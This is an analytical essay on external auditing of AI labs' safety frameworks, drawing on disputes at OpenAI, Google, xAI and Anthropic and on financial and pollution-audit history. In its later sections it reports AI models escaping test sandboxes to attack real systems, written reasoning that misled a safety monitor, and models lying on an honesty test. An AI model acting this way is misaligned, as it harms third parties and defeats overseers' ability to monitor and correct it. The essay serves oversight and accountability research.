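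OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded in the safety report that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way the framework's formal report on safeguards would require. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without the required safeguards and so breaking California law.

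OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, according to indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

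The critics seem to have the better reading, though OpenAI's has some support in the text. The phrase OpenAI relies on appears in the same row of the table, and it makes sense to read a safeguard in light of the risk it is meant to reduce. But people normally read a requirement with no stated condition as unconditional, and OpenAI admitted that the wording could give that impression. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, doesn't settle the question. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards, but the only stated condition is a High or Critical rating in some area.

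Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. The evidence in its safety report is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took this performance to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it failed the simulations that most required evading defences, and it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular.

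In this case, OpenAI was mainly interpreting its own rules, but it also supplied and judged the evidence that was decisive under its interpretation. It announced the interpretation in a note in the safety report, when the model was already being released. If OpenAI had clarified the framework a month earlier, critics could still have objected that the new rule was weaker, but they would have had much less basis for claiming that OpenAI had broken the framework.

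### Google and the updated Deep Think

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to running new evaluations when an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

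The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had run further safety evaluations, which showed that the launch could safely go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days users had access to a frontier model while Google cited tests of the older one.

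The inference is plausible but unproven, because a company can also raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer, without changing the underlying model. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also probably exaggerates what the update added. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline.

Google's first reply still seems inadequate, because a large increase in performance would trigger the commitment that Gallagher quotes, regardless of the underlying model. The second reply is better, because Google promised to evaluate and, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, did not commit to publishing the results. If Google finished suitable evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise in full.

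Nobody outside Google can tell whether it did, because the answer depends on what Google tested and when, and Google holds that evidence. A reviewer with access to dated test records could probably resolve the dispute in an afternoon.

### xAI and the limit on lying

xAI's numerical limit on lying was the kind of commitment that auditors ask for. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

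xAI did not contest the number, only whether the limit applied to a coding model. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own instead of just answering questions. A coding agent that lied about what it had done to a company's software could do damage before anyone noticed.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is how often the model lied. A result so close to the limit is hard to interpret. xAI may have made the model more honest because of its own rule, which is what a safety framework is for. It may also have worked on this particular test until the model passed. An auditor could find out by measuring honesty with a test that xAI had not seen.

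This case shows how a company benefits from both writing and interpreting its own criteria. xAI could have settled the matter in advance by including a sentence in its framework about which models the limit covered. Instead, people outside the company learned of the exception after a model had exceeded the limit.

Other evidence suggests that xAI treated its commitments loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on the model, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the one for cyberattacks. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version it published in August.

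### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Critics complain that Anthropic changed its promises and kept the strictest ones where the law cannot enforce them, but nobody alleges a breach.

In the original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to putting certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, and to pausing if it couldn't. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier AI company had made. The SaferAI researchers were less impressed by version 2.2, giving it 50% on pausing, the same score as OpenAI, Meta and xAI. They found the commitment to pause training fairly clear, but the language on models already in use weaker.

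Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law instead of submitting its existing voluntary policy. The new framework has risk tiers but, according to Gallagher, no binding safeguards attached to them. The SaferAI researchers, who have no part in that dispute, also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive and scored it for that reason. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the voluntary policy without the commitment to pause.

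The legal framework that OpenAI published in May only weakly supports Gallagher's view that companies respond to binding law by promising less. A company may keep its legal framework separate from its other promises so that it can promise more than the law demands without being fined when it falls short. Whatever the motive, regulators can enforce only the legal document.

Anthropic defended the second change mainly by pointing to competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In 2023, according to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It widened the exception in October 2024 to cover any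 developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and dropped the commitment itself in February 2026.

Holden Karnofsky defends the new version by arguing that the old one put the people applying it under pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds. Reaching a threshold might have led to a slowdown, which he says would have been commercially devastating.

Karnofsky was arguing for the change and had a reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. But a company insider gains little by admitting that commercial pressure bore on safety assessments, which makes the admission more credible. It is evidence of pressure but not of bad decisions, and at least one case counts in Anthropic's favour. Williams and colleagues recount that in 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the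 threshold that required them. Those protections allowed the release to go ahead, however, so this caution was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would have been.

OpenAI had the same incentive when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex. The company accepted the High rating, which restricted some uses of the model, but then found that the model lacked the autonomy that would have triggered the disputed safeguards. This doesn't show that the finding was wrong, but it does suggest that auditors should look hardest at decisions that a model falls just short of a threshold, especially when crossing it would be burdensome for the lab.

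The remedy is less clear. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. If they are right, stricter voluntary promises won't last, however carefully outsiders monitor them. By Karnofsky's account, even while the promises last, they can distort the measurements they depend on. Assigning the measurements to someone who loses nothing when the company slows down would address the distortion, but the company could still drop its promise.

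In February 2026, Anthropic openly revised its own policy and gave its reasons, so a compliance reviewer would have had nothing to report. This case involved the largest loss of commitment of the four, and a review against the company's own rules would have been least useful here.

### What happened inside the companies

Each of these accusations began with someone comparing public statements. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report, and xAI's stated limit with the score xAI reported. The method works best against companies that publish specific commitments and frank reports. OpenAI, for example, volunteered that its monitoring fell short, and critics used the admission against it.

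The SaferAI researchers acknowledge the same problem with their scores. Because they took each framework at face value, they may have underrated companies that do more than they put in writing and overrated those that do less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing.

An incident at OpenAI shows how much public documents can leave out. OpenAI's February 2026 safety report described a large-scale monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex with its standard tools. That summer, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing, and the company then disclosed that nobody had been monitoring that model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

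The two statements are compatible because the first concerned everyday use of Codex and the second a different model under test, so comparing documents would not have revealed the gap. The public learned of it because the model attacked another company. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power. The commitment is clear and measurable, but outsiders still can't check whether the monitoring is running.

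Employees can see such things, and the frameworks differ in how well they protect those who report them. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for promises such as letting people report breaches anonymously. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but includes no promise not to retaliate.

The documents that would settle the four disputes almost certainly exist. Google has the dates of its Deep Think evaluations, and OpenAI has whatever its Safety Advisory Group wrote about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI's records could show whether the company saw the score of 71.9% before or after deciding that a limit on lying did not cover a coding model. Anthropic's drafts and internal comments could show whether a capability assessment ever changed after someone pointed out its consequences for the company.

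## What financial auditing and a field experiment teach

Financial auditors in the early 1930s were in much the same position as today's AI reviewers. American companies largely chose their own accounting methods, so auditors had to work out what investors could learn from an audit of a company that set its own rules. The American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934) collects the letters in which the institute and the New York Stock Exchange agreed on an answer.

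### Companies that chose their own accounting rules

In September 1932 a committee of the institute, led by the accountant George O. May, described two options. A competent authority could set detailed, binding rules for every company of a given class, as regulators had done for railways. Or each company could keep choosing its own methods within broad limits, provided that it disclosed them and applied them the same way every year. The committee called the arguments against detailed rules for industrial companies "overwhelming" and recommended the second option.

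One of its examples was depreciation, the yearly charge against profits for the wearing out of plant and machinery. The straight-line and sinking-fund methods were both acceptable ways to calculate it. Suppose a company buys a machine for $1 million that will last ten years. Under the straight-line method, it charges $100,000 every year. Under the sinking-fund method, it charges what it would need to set aside each year, with interest, to have $1 million at the end. At 5% interest, that charge starts at about $79,500 and rises each year. If the company earns $150,000 before depreciation, its first-year profit is $50,000 under the straight-line method and $70,500, or 41% more, under the sinking-fund method.

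The committee thought investors need not worry much about which accounting method a company used, as long as they knew what it was and the company stuck to it, because they could then compare one year's profit with the next. The danger was that a company would switch methods without telling anyone. So the committee wanted each listed company to write its methods down, have its board adopt them, show them to any stockholder who asked, and announce material changes. The auditor would report whether the accounts followed the company's regular methods.

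This is very close to a compliance review of a safety framework, but the 1930s version was stricter in two ways. First, companies could choose their methods only within five general principles, one of which was that a company should not normally count a profit before making a sale. Second, the auditor had to describe any material change in methods since the previous year. This was required by the standard form of report that the institute and the exchange agreed in January 1934, in which the auditor also gave an opinion on whether the accounts followed "accepted principles of accounting consistently maintained by the Company". A reviewer under the same rule would have had a change to report when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

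The exchange could pressure companies because it controlled which shares it listed. In January 1933 it announced that companies applying for a listing after July 1 would need audited accounts. It also asked companies already listed to have their auditors answer six questions, including whether the auditors had received all the information they needed.

Nine leading accounting firms jointly warned the exchange in reply not to expect too much. They said an audit thorough enough to guard against every risk would be prohibitively expensive. A company's managers might have information that would change the auditor's view, and the auditor might have no way of knowing it existed. On matters of judgment, auditors would have to dissent if they found management's conclusions "manifestly unsound", but they wouldn't substitute their own view on lesser points. By that standard, a reviewer might have passed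 OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company's reading of its framework was not manifestly unsound.

Consistency is also less useful in AI safety than in accounting. An investor can learn a lot from the change in a company's profits, even if the company measures them in the same odd way every year. Someone worried about a catastrophe needs to know the current size of the risk, and a lab can apply a lenient threshold consistently for years without revealing it.

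### How the criteria moved to outside bodies

The arrangement of 1934 lasted about four years. That same year Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave it authority over how public companies prepare their accounts. At first the SEC sometimes let a company keep a doubtful accounting method if the company disclosed it. In April 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they used principles without "substantial authoritative support", whatever the company disclosed, as the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support* recounts.

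The SEC left the writing of the principles to the accountants' institute. The SEC's chief accountant had argued that the agency had neither the time nor the resources to do it. The institute took on the job in 1939 with a committee of 22, all but three of them practising accountants, and May as vice-chairman. The SEC's chairman, Jerome Frank, promised to help, but warned that if the profession failed, the agency "won't hesitate to step in to the full extent of our statutory powers". According to the SEC Historical Society's *Committee on Accounting Procedure*, the committee issued 51 bulletins over twenty years, and critics complained that it decided issues piecemeal and failed to reduce the number of alternative accounting methods.

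Its successor, the Accounting Principles Board, did little better. The SEC overruled its second opinion. In 1970 the Board split its rules on corporate acquisitions into two opinions because it seemed that a single one might not get the required two-thirds majority, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board*.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which still sets American accounting standards, replaced it in 1973. A separate foundation appointed FASB's seven full-time members, who took over from volunteers with jobs in practice or industry. Companies still tried to gain influence over the board. In 1996, after a dispute over stock options, an association of financial executives proposed changes that the SEC saw as an attempt to give companies that prepare accounts control of the foundation. The SEC's chairman threatened to withdraw recognition from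 FASB, and the foundation gave most of its seats to representatives of the public and of people who use accounts. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* adds that until 2002 the board was funded by publication sales and by contributions, mostly from accounting firms and companies, with "just a pittance from users". A law passed that year replaced the contributions with compulsory fees on companies that issue securities. When the SEC (2003) recognised FASB under the new law, it kept the power to set standards itself, but noted that it had rarely rejected one of FASB's.

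So the United States took the criteria out of the companies' control without Congress writing technical rules. The SEC could have written them but mostly used that power as a threat. This supports the earlier point that bodies other than companies and legislatures can write criteria for AI.

The history also weakens the argument that outsiders can't write standards for AI because nobody agrees on them yet. *Developments in Accounting Theory* concluded from the 1930s letters that accountants could establish no more than "a very few" fundamental principles. Accountants have since agreed on a large body of detailed rules. But a full-time standard setter came 41 years after May's letter and got secure funding 29 years after that, while some AI companies revise their frameworks several times a year.

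### When an auditor may accept a client's criteria

Accountants also report on things other than financial accounts, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions or the security of its computer systems. Under the US attestation standards, which cover this work, they may take on a job only if the criteria for judging the subject are suitable. The criteria must be relevant, free from bias, precise enough for competent people to reach similar conclusions, and complete enough to include anything that would change the conclusion.

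A client may write its own criteria, but the accountant has to judge whether they are suitable. Criteria from expert bodies that consult the public are usually considered suitable.

Several AI commitments would have trouble meeting this standard. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether xAI's limit on lying covered a coding model, or whether a model had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold for speeding up AI research, which no longer includes a number. Under the attestation standards, an accountant would have to decline to give an opinion on such criteria or first ask the company to clarify them. The company would then have to settle their meaning before it knew which interpretation would favor it.

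Suitability is still a weaker test than adequacy. A promise to spend one hour testing each model for dangerous capabilities is clear and measurable, but keeping it would do little for safety. The rule protects readers from vague or slanted criteria much better than from lenient ones.

### How auditors test a company's claims

An auditor begins by breaking the accounts into separate assertions. If a company reports that customers owe it $10 million, it asserts that these debts exist, that the list is complete, that the amounts are correct, that it is entitled to the money, and that it has classified and described the debts properly. These five kinds of assertion appear in *AS 1105*, the current American standard on audit evidence, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies.

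Auditors look for material errors, meaning errors important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. They can ignore many other errors. For example, a $2,000 mistake in a $10 million balance usually isn't material.

An auditor may first test the company's controls, such as a rule that nobody records a sale until the warehouse confirms the goods have left. If the rule works in practice, the auditor can rely more on the sales records and check fewer of them. The auditor then examines individual invoices, recalculates totals, and writes directly to customers and banks to confirm what they owe or hold. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and asking the staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works.

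Reading every invoice would take too long, so auditors often take samples. If 5% of a company's records contain a fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). If only one record in a thousand contains the fault, the chance falls to 6%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 records for a 95% chance. This is usually acceptable in accounting, because auditors can check all the largest items individually and a rare error among the small ones is unlikely to be material. AI reviewers can't use dollar values to choose which of a model's actions to check individually, and the action that matters could be one in a million.

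The selection also has to be random. When auditors pick specific items, such as suspicious ones, under AS 1105 they cannot project the results to the items they didn't pick. The problem is worse if the company does the picking. If a lab chooses 60 internal documents to show a reviewer and all are in order, the reviewer has learned very little about the lab's other documents.

Completeness is especially hard to test, because an auditor who starts from the company's records won't find anything the company left out. To find unrecorded debts, auditors can start from suppliers' statements or later payments and check whether those debts were recorded in the books.

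The auditor can issue one of four opinions. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects, and a qualified one means they are fair apart from a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the accounts are not fair. If the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion, they issue a disclaimer.

AI reviewers could use the same categories. A reviewer who had seen only the public evidence on Google's updated Deep Think, for example, would have to issue a disclaimer on whether Google had evaluated it properly. In finance, the categories help auditors get evidence because the SEC generally accepts only clean opinions on public companies' accounts. A company that withholds important documents from its auditor risks being unable to file acceptable accounts. A disclaimer would put much less pressure on an AI company unless something it wanted, such as a contract or a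 licence, depended on a clean opinion.

### Enron and the reforms of 2002

By 2001, financial auditors had criteria set by outsiders, access to company records and decades of experience. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, still gave Enron clean opinions.

Enron, an energy trading company, moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Accounting rules allowed this if, among other conditions, outside investors had put in capital worth at least 3% of a partnership's assets. Enron designed partnerships around that figure, and some still fell short of it. In late 2001 the company cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Its use of the 3% rule shows that companies can also game precise criteria written by outsiders.

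Andersen had a strong reason to please Enron. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* (2012) opens with an exchange from a 1933 Senate hearing. Arthur Carter, who also sat on May's committee, explained that his profession audited companies' financial controllers. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied that their conscience did. Apart from accounting firms' later reviews of one another, this stayed broadly true until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

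The act created the PCAOB, which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them. It also put independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. New SEC rules then stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, limited what audit partners could earn from selling them, and required the partners on each audit to rotate. But companies still pay their auditors and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

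Fairly good evidence suggests that inspecting auditors helps. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues cite the paper in *Public vs Private Bodies* among the research on what makes audits effective). The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that refused inspections, such as China, may differ in other ways, so inspections may not explain all of these differences.

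In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the financial audits they reviewed. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their risk. An opinion can also be correct without enough evidence to support it. AI has no comparable figure because nobody regularly inspects the work of its reviewers.

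### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors. In a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies neither pay nor choose their auditors.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study,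 cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system with four parts:

1. The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
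3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

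False reporting was routine under the ordinary system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

The reform eliminated most of the false reports. For all pollutants together, the regression estimates imply these figures:

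| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The difference fell by 81%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

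Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. So accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty.

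Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They caution that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. About three in ten plants also avoided scrutiny by submitting no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for this.

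The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do the work. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals to pay AI auditors from a central fund without checking their measurements.

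The conflict of interest also exists outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

For AI, the experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the result. But it doesn't show that independent auditors can make up for weak criteria, because the plants could not change the legal limits. If each plant had set its own limit, honest auditors might have reported full compliance even if pollution had not fallen.

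### Where the parallel fails

Financial auditors can get much of their evidence from outsiders, such as a bank's record of a payment or a customer's record of a purchase. When an AI company reports that a model could not help plan a biological attack, there may be no such record outside the company. A second tester can repeat the test if the company provides the model, but no outsider comparable to a bank or customer can confirm why managers decided that the model fell short of a threshold. AI reviewers therefore depend more on the company's internal records than financial auditors do.

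Accounting also has agreed units. An auditor can compare an error in dollars with the company's profit and decide whether it is material. When SaferAI researchers scored the frameworks, they found that no AI company had stated what probability of catastrophe it would find unacceptable. This difference exists partly because accounting is older. May's committee insisted that balance sheets were largely "the reflection of individual judgments" and that a company could report a profit or a loss for the same year depending on which of two acceptable methods it used. Accountants made profits comparable by agreeing on conventions. AI companies could do the same for simpler quantities, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard, long before anyone can measure the risk of a catastrophe.

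The lack of outcomes is harder to get around. When a company misstates its profits, the cash eventually runs short or someone finds the error, and the company has to restate its accounts. Investors can then see which auditors missed the error. Risk reports concern disasters that have not happened and, if the companies are right, probably never will.

Suppose a lab claims that its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while its critics put the chance at 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the lab is right and 90% if the critics are. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would give the lab's figure a probability of only 52%. The lab would also have replaced its models many times by then, so most of this slight evidence would concern models no longer in use.

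Financial accounts also describe a year that has already ended, while an AI company may change its models or safeguards the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true, so that readers would at least know when an old finding no longer applied.

Other industries may be better models than finance for the most severe risks. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, including those for annual accounts, aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. The comparison did not measure how well the regimes work, so it only weakly supports copying the nuclear one.

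The method from Gujarat could still work for AI claims that a second team can measure again soon afterwards. Independent testers could check, without warning, how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests, or whether OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm within the promised 30 minutes. Comparing their results with the first reviewer's would, over time, give that reviewer a track record of claims independently checked against outcomes. But a reviewer with an excellent record of measuring safeguards could still be badly wrong about the probability of a catastrophe.

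## What an auditor could inspect before any track record exists

An auditor examining an AI company today would have few past results to go on, because nobody has spent years comparing the company's safety claims with what later happened, or the auditor's findings with a second auditor's. But the company has records, many of them written before its staff knew an outsider might read them.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sorts the evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, records how it carries out its policies. Operational evidence comes from interviews and from watching people work. Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them. It is usually the most informative,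 but examining it is expensive and exposes more of the company's secrets.

### What the company promised and decided

To check whether a company kept its promises, an auditor first has to know what those promises were on the day of the decision. The auditor needs every dated version of the framework, any internal guidance on how to interpret it, and a list of the exceptions that managers granted.

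Small edits to a risk assessment can matter. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 and amended it three days later to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. An auditor with only the amended text couldn't tell which description the people who approved the assessment had read.

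In 2026, Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company acknowledges in its August risk report that its models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. An auditor would want dated drafts of the new wording and any dated assessments of models under the old wording, because the change would look much worse if staff had already concluded that a model crossed the old threshold.

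In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

A company could backdate a clarification or grant an exception orally. Web archives and the copies the company sent to regulators would expose a false date. Oral exceptions are harder to find, but an auditor can look for releases where a required step is missing and ask who waived it.

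An auditor could use release records and board minutes to check whether the right people made a decision and what they knew at the time. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that taught it to respect boundaries and one without those tasks. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, though within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. The minutes could show whether the people who approved the release saw the lower scores, and who judged the drop to be normal variation.

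Minutes can also record a decision without the argument behind it. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude access to internal messages and documents and had it review a draft of the August risk report. According to The Next Web, Claude reported that the decision to raise one of the risk ratings "was genuinely contested inside the company". An auditor could learn about such disagreements by interviewing people who opposed the decision. The auditor could also use timestamps in the system that deploys models to check separately whether approval came before release.

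### Logs of tests, monitoring and computing

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous usually depends on tests it failed. But a model may fail because a tool broke or time ran out. A company could also run a test several times and report only the lowest score, or make little effort to get the model's best performance. An auditor can find these problems in the raw logs, but usually not in a summary.

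*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes what reading evaluation transcripts involves. Researchers examined 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by nine models, with ten attempts per model and task. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. The researchers found that profiling what the models did helped guard against problems that would have undermined their claims about capability.

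An auditor should treat the reasoning a model writes out as it works with some suspicion. During security tests in 2026, Claude models that were supposed to have no internet access reached the real internet and broke into other organisations' systems. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgment after its researchers reran the models from edited transcripts. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning.

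The best independent check is to repeat a sample of the tests with questions the company hasn't seen. Readers often can't tell from published evaluations whether the testers could have done this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how well they described parts of the process. The average was 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid.

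Monitoring logs show whether safeguards work every day, including on models the public can't use. They omit traffic that never reached the monitor, so an auditor can compare the number of requests the monitor processed with the total the company's servers handled. If the servers handled 10 million requests in a month and the monitor processed 9.6 million, someone has to account for the other 400,000. Billing records or a cloud provider's logs would give a total that the safety team does not control. The auditor can also send a harmless request that ought to set off an alarm and time the response.

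Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. An auditor would want to know which uses are still unmonitored. An auditor would also want to know which systems a company's security measures cover, because the company could present a well-guarded public service while leaving its training systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing only the public service would then badly underestimate the risk of theft.

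An auditor can use training and computing records to check whether a company has disclosed all its models. In its August report, for example, Anthropic revealed an internal model called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. One way to look for undisclosed models is compute accounting, which means comparing the computing power a company has with the uses it reports. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and its logs account for 65 million. The missing 7 million would be enough to run 10,000 chips for 29 days. Some chips will have been idle or under repair, but the company should have records of that too. Chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use can help confirm the total. Brundage and colleagues caution that compute accounting is technically hard, and that less intensive audits will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

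### Incidents and what the staff know

An auditor can use an incident log to check whether a company notices and fixes its failures. A short log is ambiguous, because the company may have few incidents or may just record few. Rewarding companies for short logs would encourage them to record fewer incidents.

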